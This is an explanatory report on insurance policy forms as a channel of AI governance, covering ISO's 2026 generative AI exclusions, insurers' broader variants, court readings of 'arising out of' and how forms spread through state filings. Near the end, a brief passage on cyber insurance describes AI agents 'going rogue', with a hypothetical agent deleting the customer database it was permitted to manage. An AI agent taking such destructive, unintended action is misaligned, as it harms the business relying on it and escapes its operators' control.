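# Standard insurance policy forms as a channel of AI governance

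## What is a standard policy form, and how could one govern the use of AI?

A standard policy form is insurance contract wording that one organization drafts for many insurers to use. In the United States, the main drafter for property and liability insurance is the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO's first exclusions for generative AI (AI that produces content such as text, images and code) became available to insurers. An exclusion is a term listing losses the insurer will not pay for. Some analysts expect such terms to affect how American businesses use AI more than most AI legislation does.

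Suppose a roofing firm with a dozen employees renews its general liability policy, the common business policy covering claims by outsiders for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. The renewal adds a page, Insurance Services Office (ISO)'s *Exclusion* (2025), form number CG 40 48 01 26, which removes cover for defamation and similar claims arising out of generative AI. The owner then uses a chatbot to write an online advertisement, the chatbot makes up a safety violation by a rival roofer, and the rival sues. A year earlier the insurer would probably have paid for the firm's lawyers and any settlement, but now the firm pays for both. ISO drafted the page, the state insurance department received it for review, and the insurer attached it, all without a vote by any legislature.

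The roofer is hypothetical, but insurers have filed such forms in 49 states and the District of Columbia, according to a count by the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). By July 31, 2026, there were 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions, and 2,369 of them were in force, meaning that the insurer could use the form in that state. The count does not show how many customers' policies have the form attached.

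### The parties and the parts of a policy

AmGUARD Insurance Company's *Common Policy Declarations* (2024) is the opening page of an ordinary small policy, and it names most of the parties. AmGUARD is the insurer, the neighborhood associations of Kirkland, Washington, are the insured, and Care Providers Insurance Services is the intermediary. The premium is $4,153 for the year. Intermediaries are called agents if they act for the insurer and brokers if they act for the customer. A small business usually depends on one or the other to notice changes in its policy's wording.

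A reinsurer insures insurers by taking on part of the losses they do not want to carry alone. It normally does not appear on the customer's papers. Reinsurers have a particular reason to worry about AI, because it could cause correlated losses. A fault in one widely used model could lead to claims from thousands of policyholders at once, and a reinsurer that covers many insurers would bear part of the losses from all of them.

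A policy consists of several documents. The declarations record who has bought what, for how long and at what price. The coverage form for general liability is usually ISO's CG 00 01. ISO calls these two documents, together with a set of common conditions and any endorsements, a "coverage part" (PropertyCasualty360, *Commercial General Liability Program*, 2010). A business can buy one coverage part alone or combine it with others, such as property or crime.

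A coverage form's basic promise is in its insuring agreement. In ISO's wording, reproduced in Philadelphia Insurance Companies' *Commercial General Liability Coverage Form*, the insurer promises to cover whatever the insured "becomes legally obligated to pay as damages" for certain kinds of harm. Exclusions remove classes of loss from that coverage. Definitions fix the meaning of every word that the form prints in quotation marks, so a drafter can widen an exclusion by widening the definition of a word it uses. American courts generally expect the insured to show that the loss falls within the insuring agreement, and the insurer to show that an exclusion applies.

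A policy's limits cap how much the insurer pays. A small-business policy on file with the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (2016) has limits of $1 million for any one occurrence and $2 million overall, for a premium of $650.

An endorsement is a document attached to a policy that adds to, removes or changes its terms, and it prevails over the underlying form. Insurers do most of their tailoring of policies through endorsements. AmGUARD's schedule for the Kirkland associations lists 36 documents, 17 of which have "exclusion" in the title, for subjects that include asbestos, lead, fungus and pollution. The policy predates the AI forms. To add CG 40 48 to such a policy, an insurer needs to insert only one sentence among the exclusions and one definition at the back.

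### What general liability insurance pays for

Coverage A of the general liability form pays for bodily injury and property damage. The harm must come from an "occurrence", essentially an accident, and must happen during the policy period. If the roofer's ladder falls on a passer-by, or a badly sealed roof floods the offices below, the claim belongs under Coverage A.

Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", a set of named wrongs. InsuranceXDate, an insurance reference site, lists false arrest, malicious prosecution, wrongful eviction and defamation among them. The set also includes some invasions of privacy and some uses of another company's advertising ideas. Coverage B is the part most exposed to AI that generates text and images, which is why ISO offers an exclusion, CG 40 48, for Coverage B alone. Its broader form, CG 40 47, removes generative AI losses from both coverages,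 according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the agents' trade association Big "I".

Under either coverage the insurer takes on two duties, which the California Supreme Court set out in *Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's of London v. Superior Court*. It must defend the insured against a suit that alleges covered harm, and it must indemnify the insured for covered harm that the claimant proves. For a small firm the defense can matter more than the indemnity, because legal fees can bankrupt the firm even if it wins. If an exclusion clearly applies, the insurer has neither duty.

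Much of what can go wrong with AI falls outside general liability. Suppose a chatbot gives the roofer the wrong figure for how much weight a flat roof will bear. If the roof collapses on a tenant, the claim is for bodily injury. If an inspector catches the mistake first and the building's owner only has to pay for a redesign, nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged, so the loss falls under professional liability insurance (also called errors and omissions), which covers the financial consequences of bad work or advice. A leak of customers' records through an AI tool falls under cyber insurance. A suit by investors accusing the firm's managers of exaggerating AI's effect on profits would fall under directors' and officers' insurance. Verisk's *ISO's Policy Forms* (2019) includes cyber and directors' and officers' insurance among the lines for which ISO drafts forms, but insurers write more of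 their own wording in those lines than in general liability.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reproduces a chart of how these lines divide AI risks. The chart sets 14 categories of AI risk against eight lines of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 13 have cover available, 9 have limited cover and 90 have none. CSIS overstates the case when it reads the chart as showing insurers in retreat, because any division of labor between policies would leave many of the 90 gaps. For example, nobody expects cyber insurance to pay for a collapsed roof.

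### Silent and affirmative cover

Until recently, almost no general liability policy mentioned AI. The roofer whose roof collapsed would have had a claim whether the wrong figure came from a chatbot or an employee, as long as no exclusion applied. Cover for AI losses that exists only because the policy does not mention AI is called silent cover. Insurers never set a price for it, and MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* compares it to the unpriced exposure to computer attacks that insurers spent years resolving.

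Affirmative cover expressly names AI losses and states the terms on which the insurer pays them. CSIS cites the insurer CFC, which wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026, and estimates that a customer can buy at most $25 million to $50 million of cover from the specialist insurers. An insurer can therefore end a policy's silence on AI by either covering AI losses or excluding them. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of Silent AI* finds that insurers more commonly exclude them. Each insurer can choose, because ISO's AI endorsements are optional.

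### ISO and Verisk

That freedom to choose is fairly new in American insurance. In the nineteenth century a series of citywide fires bankrupted many insurers, and 75 companies set up the National Board of Fire Underwriters to stop the price-cutting that had left them short of reserves. The Insurance Services Office (1996) recounted this history when it proposed to become a for-profit company. The National Board was a rating bureau, which fixed both the prices and the policy language its members had to use. It gave up in 1877 under competition from outsiders, but regional bureaus followed its model, and some states made membership compulsory. Over time states began to let insurers depart from bureau rates and subscribe to only part of a bureau's service.

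ISO replaced many of these bureaus in 1971, as a nonprofit association of insurers. Its charter prohibited it from requiring any insurer to follow its rates or wording. A bureau's exclusion had bound every member, but each insurer decides whether to adopt an ISO exclusion. Insurers gave up control of ISO's board in 1995, and the following year the board voted to convert ISO into a for-profit corporation. In 2008 ISO created Verisk as a holding company, and Verisk's shares began trading in October 2009.

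Verisk had revenue of $3.07 billion in 2025, most of it from subscriptions. Besides policy language, it sells "loss costs", estimates of future claims that insurers use in setting prices. It also sells models of hurricanes and earthquakes, and a database of 1.9 billion claims for detecting fraud. Verisk's *2025 Annual Report* counts 16,000 active policy forms across 32 lines of insurance. Verisk's *2025 Year in Review* reports that the company revised or introduced more than 783 forms that year, including the generative AI endorsements.

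All of the 100 largest American property and casualty insurers are Verisk clients. This is weaker evidence of how many policies use ISO wording, since a client may buy Verisk's fraud database but write its own contracts. Better evidence for general liability comes from Argo Group's *Ascend With Argo* (2020), an insurer's guide to the line, which says CG 00 01 is the form its readers will encounter most often and the model for many insurers' own forms. Verisk says regulators also use its programs as a benchmark when an insurer submits something different, so ISO's text influences even policies that don't contain it.

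### How wording could act like a rule

An exclusion does not stop the roofer from using a chatbot for every advertisement it runs. The argument that private wording can still act like a rule depends on how badly a business needs its cover, and CSIS makes the strongest form of that argument. It says that for many businesses, perhaps most, an activity they cannot insure is in effect prohibited. It calls insurance the most important "de facto regulator" of American AI deployment and says that it is currently regulating "by withdrawal".

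It opens with the example of the oil trade. Nearly all major oil ports require a tanker to have liability insurance before it docks. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

Ordinary firms face milder versions of the same demand. CSIS says business customers routinely refuse suppliers that cannot prove they have the relevant cover. Governments ask for proof too. A contract amendment published by Cook County, Illinois, has a certificate of insurance attached. Nevada's risk-management office keeps among its contract documents Insurance Services Office's *Additional Insured* (1984), an endorsement that extends one firm's policy to protect another party. Lenders also have a stake. Under the Kirkland policy's conditions, AmGUARD must notify any mortgage holder named in the policy before it cancels.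 A firm also needs an insurer to pay for its defense if a customer or a stranger sues.

But the tanker is a poor comparison for an AI exclusion, because the tanker had no insurance. The roofer still has a general liability policy with the same limits as before, and can still show a certificate to prove it. The standard certificate, like the one in Cook County's file, has boxes for policy numbers, dates and limits but none for exclusions. Unless customers and lenders start asking specifically about AI wording, the roofer keeps its contracts and loans, and the only pressure on it comes from a possible lawsuit.

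People who call insurance a regulator of AI may also mean quite different things. The weakest claim is that policy forms determine who pays for harm. Once an insurer has attached an exclusion, this is close to true by definition, though it depends on how a court reads the words. The exclusion moves the cost from the insurer to the roofer or, if the roofer has too few assets to pay (is "judgment-proof"), to the rival it defamed. Legislatures do something similar when they write liability law, so this is a kind of governance, but it need not change what anyone does with AI.

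A stronger claim is that forms change conduct. This requires the owner to know about the page, expect it to matter, and find it cheaper to give up or supervise the chatbot than to run the risk. Economic theory offers some support. Insurance weakens the incentive to take care because someone else bears the loss, a problem known as moral hazard, so removing the insurance should restore the incentive. The effect should be weakest for firms with little to lose, which can walk away from a judgment they cannot pay.

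The strongest claim is that forms reduce harm, but they can change conduct without doing so. A roofer who stops publishing unchecked chatbot text will defame fewer rivals, but one who gives up software that was catching errors in load calculations may injure more tenants. CSIS's historical cases of insurers making the world safer mostly involve some kind of standard. Fire underwriters founded the body that writes fire codes, and car insurers paid for crash tests. An ordinary liability policy can involve little such safety work. In the Kirkland policy, AmGUARD keeps the right to inspect, but the conditions state, "We do not make safety inspections." ISO's one-page AI exclusion also sets no standard, so a roofer who checks every AI-written advertisement loses the same cover as one who checks none.

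## What do the new AI clauses say, and which losses do they remove?

ISO's broadest generative AI exclusion, CG 40 47, adds one sentence to Coverage A, one to Coverage B and a definition, all of which PropertyCasualty360 reprints. The Coverage A sentence excludes any bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI, and the Coverage B sentence does the same for personal and advertising injury. CG 40 48, the form in the roofer's renewal, has only the Coverage B exclusion. If a chatbot's wrong load figure brings a roof down on a tenant, the insurer still pays under CG 40 48 but probably not under CG 40 47.

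The third form, CG 35 08, amends a separate coverage part that some businesses buy for products and completed operations alone, according to the text Insurance Services Office published. Most small contractors will never see it. Completed operations means harm from finished work, such as a gutter that falls a year after the roofer installed it. Rosanes describes CG 35 08 as the form aimed at this harm, which can be confusing because an ordinary general liability policy already includes it in Coverage A, and CG 40 47 removes it there.

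Trades Coverage counts six ISO forms from July 2025, though Rosanes names only these three. The others are probably versions for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim has used up the limits of the policy beneath them. This is an inference, because Verisk does not give the form numbers. In 2025 Verisk filed an update to its commercial umbrella program and reported generative AI endorsements in several lines of business. It scheduled the equivalents for farm and businessowners policies (packages for small firms) for 2026, too late to be among the six.

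PropertyCasualty360's commentary says ISO's general liability program never contemplated AI losses and that the new exclusions "clarify this intent", yet it warns that attaching one will generally reduce cover, because nothing excluded AI before. If adding an exclusion reduces cover, a policy without one presumably still has that cover. Lathrop GPM, a law firm, makes this argument about insurers' rush to exclude AI, and it should help any business whose policy still doesn't mention AI.

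### Testing ISO's definition of generative AI

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based system or model that has learned from data and can "create content or responses", including but not limited to text, images, audio, video and code. According to Big "I", Verisk based the definition on government sources and on definitions from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators.

A chatbot built on a language model clearly meets the definition. An older website chatbot that follows a programmer's script does not learn from data, so it falls outside the definition. A customer may not be able to tell them apart.

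The exclusion can also apply to code assistants, since ISO's definition of generative AI lists code as an output. Suppose a programmer accepts a faulty line of code from an assistant for a garage door controller, and the door later closes on a child. The garage door contains no AI, but the manufacturer's insurer can argue that the injury arose out of generative AI because an AI system wrote the faulty line.

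A spam filter is harder to classify because it learns from data but produces only a label. Big "I" draws the usual distinction between regular AI, which processes data and makes decisions, and generative AI, which creates new content. Under that distinction, the filter is not generative AI. An insurer could reply that ISO wrote "content or responses", and that sorting a message is a response to it. This argument seems weak, because almost every machine-learning system responds to its input, so the word "generative" would not narrow the definition.

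The same doubt applies to one of the industry's own examples of why AI worries insurers. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a badly calibrated vision system on a production line that lets a whole defective run through, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. If the system only marks parts "pass" or "fail", it is no more generative than the spam filter, and ISO's exclusion would leave the insurer covering the kind of correlated loss that worries it.

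The definition also depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it did when the loss occurred. An inspection camera built on a general-purpose model that can also write text is generative AI in ISO's sense, even if it only ever outputs "fail". Two factories could have different cover for inspection systems that do the same job, because one vendor built its product on a larger model. The factories may not know which kind they have.

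### How courts read "arising out of"

ISO's CG 40 47 links the technology to the injury only through the phrase "arising out of", so the breadth of the exclusion depends on how close a connection courts demand. It does not require that the insured be the one using the AI, or that the AI make a mistake. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, written by construction lawyers, describes it as language for claims arising from AI "outputs", a word ISO did not use.

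State law governs insurance contracts, and state courts disagree about how broadly to read "arising out of." Florida's Supreme Court read it broadly in *Taurus Holdings v. U.S. Fidelity & Guaranty* (2005). Cities had sued the gun maker Taurus over the costs of gun violence, and its policies excluded injuries arising out of its products. The court required more than a coincidence between product and injury but less than proximate cause, the closer causal link a claimant normally has to prove in a negligence suit, so the policies did not cover Taurus for the cities' claims.

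The Texas Supreme Court has a simpler test. In *Utica National Insurance v. American Indemnity* (2004), it explained that "arising out of" requires only but-for causation (the injury would not have happened without the excluded thing), while "due to" requires a more direct cause. The exclusion in that case used "due to", so the insurer could not rely on it merely because a professional service was part of the chain of events. If ISO had written "due to generative artificial intelligence", the exclusion would be noticeably narrower in Texas.

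Other courts have read "arising out of" more narrowly when it appears in an exclusion. South Carolina's Supreme Court read it as "caused by" in *McPherson v. Michigan Mutual Insurance* (1993). In *Flomerfelt v. Cardiello* (2010), a guest overdosed on drugs and alcohol at a party, and the host's policy excluded injuries arising out of illegal drugs. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the insurer had to defend the host because the alcohol might have caused the harm separately.

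In California, an insurer may have to pay for an accident with two causes even if the policy excludes one of them. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man had filed down the trigger of his pistol, and it went off and injured a passenger while he was driving over rough ground. His homeowner's policy excluded injuries arising out of the use of a motor vehicle, but the California Supreme Court made the insurer pay because filing the trigger was a separate act of negligence that the policy covered. ISO's standard property forms have wording that can defeat this argument, because it excludes certain losses, such as floods, regardless of any other contributing cause. ISO did not put that wording into the AI exclusions.

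These cases help assess some of the broader warnings about the AI forms. A presenter quoted in Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* said the language could produce "a total exclusion for any loss where AI played a role". Lathrop GPM says even incidental use of AI may be enough to trigger an exclusion. That is right if "incidental" means that AI did a small part of the job and that part went wrong. But if AI did its part correctly and the harm came from something else, the loss should still be covered, even under Florida's wide test.

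In July, Lathrop GPM partner Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that no leading decision had yet shown how courts would interpret the AI exclusions (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). In December, Lyons still described the coverage fights as "coming". McMullin expects the first disputes to be over professional liability and directors' and officers' policies, where some insurers have used much broader wording than ISO's.

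### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

The best-known example is W. R. Berkley's form PC 51380, which the insurer titled an "absolute" AI exclusion. It is for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability policies (the last covers people who run employee benefit plans). It is not a general liability form, so the roofer would encounter it only after buying one of those policies. *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, a National Law Review article by lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth, reproduces the text.

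Berkley excludes any claim based on, arising from or attributable to the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. The exclusion covers use "by any person or entity", so it applies to a supplier's AI as well as the customer's own. Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or content, which clearly includes a spam filter or an inspection camera. Much of the wording matches the OECD's definition of an AI system, which governments have used to decide what AI policy should apply to. A wide definition suits that purpose because a regulator can then impose duties on only the risky systems within it, whereas Berkley's exclusion applies to every system the definition covers.

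Berkley's exclusion gives an unusually long list of examples. One clause excludes claims over a failure to detect AI content that someone else made, which could apply to a bookkeeper who pays a fake invoice after a call from a cloned voice. Another excludes claims over promises made by a customer-service chatbot. A third excludes claims over inadequate AI policies, procedures or training, or the lack of any. So a company that writes a careful AI policy gets no more cover from Berkley than one that never considered the matter.

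The exclusion also applies to what a company says about AI. Investors have begun to bring "AI washing" suits, which accuse companies of exaggerating their use of AI. Berkley removes cover for claims over any actual or alleged statement about AI in the business, so a company that used hardly any AI could still lose its cover for such a suit. The exclusion also applies to statements about the threat that AI poses to the company, including from competitors. Lathrop GPM points out that regulators and investors often require or encourage these disclosures. The last two clauses exclude alleged violations of AI laws and any demand that the company investigate or respond to AI's risks.

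Other insurers have written their own variants for different policies. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one that excludes claims "in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI. This is wider than ISO's wording because "in any way involving" requires almost no causal link between the AI use and the claim. It is also narrower because it applies only to the insured's own use, while ISO's exclusion can apply when a subcontractor or a software vendor used the AI.

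### When an allegation is enough

The word "alleged" in an AI exclusion lets an insurer refuse a claim even if the allegation about AI turns out to be false. ISO left the word out of its AI forms, although the same 2026 package excludes injuries arising out of "actual, alleged or threatened assault or battery" and "actual or alleged" human trafficking. A court comparing the endorsements could reasonably conclude that ISO's AI exclusion applies only where AI actually played a part.

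The difference matters a great deal for the duty to defend. In most states, an insurer decides whether to provide a lawyer by comparing the policy with the claimant's complaint, before anyone knows which allegations are true. If the roofer's owner wrote the advertisement personally but the rival's complaint wrongly blames a chatbot, the insurer might at first refuse to defend under ISO's wording, because the complaint puts the whole claim inside the exclusion. Some states, including New York, would require the insurer to consider any facts it knows that suggest the claim is covered. If the owner proves at trial that no AI was involved but still loses the defamation case, the insurer owes the damages.

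Under an "actual or alleged" exclusion, the owner could prove the same thing and still get nothing. The Hunton lawyers suggest an insurer might reduce Berkley's wording to the single question "does the claim reference AI?" That reading would go too far, because the claim must still be based upon, arise out of or be attributable to the alleged use, and a passing mention in a long complaint may not meet that test. But the customer would have to argue the point while paying for its own defense.

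The claimant therefore has some control over whether the defendant's insurance applies. The claimant's lawyer usually wants the insurer involved, because the insurer has money, and so may leave AI out of the complaint. But the best evidence of negligence may be that the defendant let a chatbot do the work and nobody checked it. When a complaint alleges both AI and other causes, most states require the insurer to defend the suit if any part of it might be covered.

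### One estimate and one advertisement

In a 2026 survey that Rosanes cites, cost estimating was the most common use of AI among contractors, at 24 percent. Suppose a contractor asks a generative AI tool to work out the materials for a shop canopy and does the rest of the job without AI. The tool undercounts the steel connectors, the crew installs what arrives, and eight months later the canopy falls on a shopper.

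Without an AI exclusion, this is an ordinary Coverage A claim for completed operations, and the insurer would pay. With CG 40 47 attached, the insurer must first show that the estimating tool was generative AI, which is easy for a chatbot and arguable for software that only measures drawings. It must then connect the tool to the collapse. If the crew would have fitted enough connectors had the count been right, Florida and Texas courts would probably find the connection sufficient. A human estimator's approval of the figure would not obviously break that connection.

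Small changes to the facts alter the result. If the estimate was right and the crew left connectors out, the AI did not contribute and the insurer should pay. If the estimate was wrong and the crew also skipped half the bolts, a Californian contractor could cite the pistol case and argue that the missing bolts were an independent, covered cause. The insurer will need to know who used which tool for which number, so a contractor's good records of its AI use may help the insurer deny the claim.

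In the roofer's advertisement, the chatbot made up the falsehood about the rival, so the causal link is strong however a court reads the clauses, and both CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 remove the cover. The result should be different if the owner wrote the false sentence and used the chatbot only to correct the spelling, because the rival would have suffered the same harm without the chatbot.

| Wording | AI estimate, shopper injured | AI-written advertisement, rival defamed |
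|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | No cover if the AI error helped cause the collapse | No cover |
| ISO CG 40 48 | Covered | No cover |
| ISO CG 35 08 | No cover, but only where the contractor bought the separate products and completed operations part | Makes no difference, since that part never covered defamation |
| Variant quoted by Dubose and Van Houten | No cover, perhaps even if the estimate was correct | No cover, perhaps even if the chatbot only fixed the spelling |
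| Berkley PC 51380 | No effect on general liability; removes any cover under a professional policy that carries it | The same |

Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports another example from a white paper by the law firm Reed Smith and Haven Safety AI, which sells AI software for investigating accidents. In it, an employer uses AI to investigate an incident, and the AI's output contributes to a worker's later injury. General liability policies normally exclude injuries to a firm's own employees, which workers' compensation insurance covers, so the AI exclusion would matter most when the injured person works for someone else on the site.

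Most of the AI lawsuits filed so far are unlike the canopy and advertisement examples. PropertyCasualty360's *Umbrella and excess liability challenges in the era of autonomous tech* (2026) puts the number of generative AI cases at more than 700 by late 2025, over issues including copyright, biased algorithms and bodily injury. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited by Insurance Journal, found that patent claims made up 11.9 percent of AI-related suits and copyright claims 11.2 percent. The standard general liability form already excludes patent claims, and it covers copyright claims only when the infringement is in the insured's own advertisement. ISO's exclusions therefore remove little or no coverage for patent and copyright suits. They matter far more for suits over physical harm, such as one described by Big "I" in which parents allege that a chatbot contributed to their child's suicide.

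### Sublimits and narrower wording

An insurer worried about AI can set a sublimit instead of excluding it. A sublimit is a lower cap on one kind of loss within the policy's overall limit. For example, a policy with a $1 million limit might pay no more than $100,000 for claims arising out of generative AI. The customer keeps some protection, and the insurer limits what it would pay on each policy if many customers had AI losses at once.

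For a small firm, much of a sublimit's value depends on whether legal costs count toward it. Under the standard general liability form, the insurer pays for the defense on top of the limit and stops only once it has spent the limit on settlements or judgments. If an AI sublimit works the same way, the roofer gets a full legal defense plus up to $100,000 for the rival. If legal costs count toward the sublimit, they could use it up before the case reaches trial. Under a sublimit, the insurer and the firm can still argue over "arising out of", but with less money at stake.

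ISO's three general liability forms for AI include no sublimit, so an insurer that wants one has to draft it. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusions, defended them to Insurance Journal on the grounds that an underwriter who could not exclude AI might refuse the customer altogether. That is plausible for a company that sells AI products, but less so for a roofing firm with a chatbot, since insurers willingly covered such firms until 2026. McMullin thinks some insurers will avoid broad exclusions to stay competitive, or will charge extra to cover AI.

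Customers can also ask for better wording. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage*, written for policyholders, recommends negotiating to remove phrases like "arising out of" and to add exceptions for incidental use or for bodily injury. An exception for incidental use would protect the contractor with the single estimate. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has also pressed insurers for better wording. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes his warning of "real confusion and uncertainty" and reports a call for a more nuanced approach. Large companies have brokers like Marsh and lawyers like Jones Day to argue for them, but a firm paying a few hundred dollars for its policy will usually get the standard wording or nothing.

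### AI agents

AI agents are programs that take actions, such as placing orders or changing files, with little supervision. Verisk's list of commercial filings planned for 2026 includes generative AI exclusions for businessowners and farm policies, but none specifically for agents.

ISO may not need a separate exclusion for AI agents in general liability. An agent built on a language model can write text and code, so it already meets the definition of generative AI. CG 40 47 excludes injuries arising out of generative AI and is not limited to the content it produces, so the exclusion can apply as easily to an agent that orders the wrong solvent for a cleaning crew as to a chatbot that recommends it.

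AI agents are a bigger problem for the wording of cyber insurance, which often pays only if someone broke into a computer system. Rooprai and Saini (2026) report in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that insurers who spent years settling what counts as a hack now have to revise their policies. If a company gives an agent permission to manage its customer database and the agent deletes it, nobody has broken in, so a policy that covers only unauthorized access might not pay, even without an AI exclusion.

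## How does wording drafted in one office reach thousands of policies?

The page in the roofer's renewal took about six months to get there. ISO published its generative AI exclusions in July 2025. According to Rosanes, insurers began submitting them to state regulators a month later. The forms became available in January 2026. Because they are optional, each insurer then had to decide whether to use them and for which customers.

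### Drafting the exclusion

The evidence only partly supports the idea that insurers, who are ISO's customers, asked for an AI exclusion and ISO then wrote one. Verisk said carriers had shown great interest, according to Big "I", but by then Verisk had forms to show them. McMullin, the Lathrop GPM partner, told Insurance Journal that the ISO exclusions were "the spark of this AI exclusion boom", which would mean that much of the demand came after the forms. Lam, who helped write them, said insurers take a strong interest in any new endorsement, whether it adds or removes cover.

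ISO also looks for new risks itself. Verisk tracked more than 60 emerging risks in 2025 and analyzed about 17,600 legislative bills and 22,000 regulatory actions. Still, some insurers would probably have excluded AI without ISO's help, since Berkley introduced its own, much broader wording the same year.

ISO takes its drafts to advisory panels, where staff from participating insurers comment on them. Agents have less influence, through a Big "I" technical committee that meets with Verisk once a year to suggest changes to existing forms and propose new ones.

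ISO can influence policies even through wording it never files with a regulator. Verisk runs a "Forms Incubator", an online collection of draft wording that ISO's panels have already discussed. Some drafts are on their way to state regulators, others are still in development, and Verisk has no plans to file the rest. Insurers can still read those and presumably adapt them for their own filings.

ISO's AI wording for other kinds of insurance is at an earlier stage. Verisk planned to file cyber endorsements in 2026 that would address generative AI. It also scheduled panel meetings for the first half of 2026 on professional liability and on employment and management liability, with AI on both agendas. Berkley already has an exclusion in those lines, so ISO is following insurers' own drafting there.

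### Filing in each state

After the panels comment, ISO makes a multistate filing, which submits the same basic forms to many state insurance departments, with changes where state law requires them. In 2025, Verisk submitted about 1,998 filings of forms, rules and loss costs and sent insurers 3,555 circulars, which are notices of changes to coverage and pricing. One circular listed by PropertyCasualty360 (2025) announced that ISO's revised personal umbrella policy was taking effect in 29 jurisdictions, along with any state supplements. A national program can therefore reach some states before others.

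States regulate insurance in the United States, and they review forms in different ways:

- Under prior approval, an insurer cannot use a form until the regulator approves it. Many of these laws set a deadline, after which the regulator's silence counts as approval.
- Under file-and-use, the insurer must submit the form before using it but does not need to wait for a decision. Some states impose a short waiting period, and the regulator can still object later.
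- Under use-and-file, the insurer can start using the form and submit it shortly afterwards.
- Some states require no filing for certain commercial policies, or exempt policies sold to large companies, on the theory that a company with its own risk manager can look after itself.

A state may apply different rules to different kinds of insurance, so "approved" can mean that an official read an AI exclusion closely, or only that a deadline passed.

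Deadlines also encourage insurers to file early. Big "I" explains that an insurer may submit a form well before it is ready to use it, just to start the clock. The article calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer can hold for customers it considers risky or for a change in the law.

Insuraviews, a company that compiles insurers' filings, has identified four reasons regulators rejected AI exclusions: the wording was too broad, lacked an adequate definition of generative AI, removed the insurer's duty to defend, or conflicted with a new state AI law. ISO's exclusions come with a definition, so an insurer that adopts them avoids at least one of these objections.

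### Surplus lines

Insurers that are not licensed in a state can still sell there through the surplus lines market, which serves customers whom licensed insurers turn away. A broker usually has to try the licensed market first. Surplus lines insurers generally do not have to file their forms, so one of them could draft an AI exclusion and attach it to policies in the same week. State guaranty funds, which pay claims when a licensed insurer fails, normally do not cover surplus lines policies.

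Many roofers buy their liability insurance in the surplus lines market because their trade is dangerous. State review of ISO's wording may be irrelevant to them, but that wording can still reach them because Verisk also sells ISO's forms to surplus lines insurers.

### Adoption and renewal

Once a state has cleared ISO's filing, insurers can adopt the form with little work. In many states, an insurer that has authorized ISO to file on its behalf can begin using the form on ISO's effective date, and needs its own filing only if it wants a different date or different wording.

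An insurer that has adopted the exclusion may attach it to policies, and an underwriter or an underwriting rule then determines which customers get it. Big "I" expects underwriters to choose case by case. That is realistic for a large manufacturer, but for the roofer the insurer is more likely to set one rule for all small contractors and have its software add the exclusion.

Most business policies last one year, so new exclusions usually appear at renewal. Many states require insurers to warn customers before renewing a policy on reduced terms, and courts have often held insurers to the old terms when the notice was missing or unclear. A roofer who never received proper notice of CG 40 48 may therefore have an argument for coverage even though the exclusion is in the policy.

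An agent or broker may also explain the change. Big "I" advises agents to compare the form numbers and edition dates on each renewal with those on the old policy, and to tell customers about anything that reduces their cover. This also protects agents, because a customer who discovers an exclusion only after a claim may sue the agent. Rosanes points out that large construction companies also have risk managers who follow insurers' filings. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that in October brokers were still urging businesses to check their cover.

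The people who hire contractors may not notice the change either. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that many project owners and public agencies assume a standard ISO liability policy gives broad protection against injury and damage claims. Most construction contracts do not mention AI, so a contractor with the new exclusion could breach the insurance terms of its contract without either side realizing it. Gallagher is a broker and benefits when contractors seek advice, but the warning is reasonable because, after decades of standard wording, these customers are used to asking for the usual policy without reading it.

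### Why insurers want the same wording

Competing insurers have several reasons to use the same contract. One is that courts build up a record of interpreting shared wording. An insurer that uses ISO's general liability form can look up how judges have read almost every sentence in it. The AI exclusions have no such record yet, although the phrase "arising out of" has a long one.

Shared wording can also hurt insurers in court. Judges generally read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favor, and if one insurer loses in a state's highest court, the ruling affects every insurer there that uses the same words. Big "I" calls it "a matter of speculation" whether ISO's language is easier to defend than an insurer's own.

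Insurers also want common wording because they pool their data. A small insurer with 300 roofers cannot predict next year's claims from its own experience, because one collapsed roof would distort the figures. ISO solves this by combining claims from many insurers, and Verisk processed about 3.5 billion statistical records in 2025. The combined figures are useful only if the policies cover roughly the same things. If only half the insurers covered pollution claims, the average would be wrong for all of them.

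Pooling has not helped much with AI so far. Under silent cover, insurers had little reason to record whether a chatbot had contributed to a loss. A mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the London insurance market, cited by CSIS, found that insurers collected little data on their customers' use of AI. Widespread exclusions could prolong the problem, because excluded AI losses will not appear in the claims data insurers would need to price cover later.

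Cost is another reason to use standard forms. An insurer that writes its own exclusion has to pay lawyers to draft it and staff to file it state by state, then keep it up to date as the law changes. Verisk's subscribers share most of that cost. Verisk also sells software that compares forms, and planned a feature for 2026 that would show insurers how a change in ISO's wording affects their own. The software gives even insurers that write their own policies a reason to follow ISO's changes.

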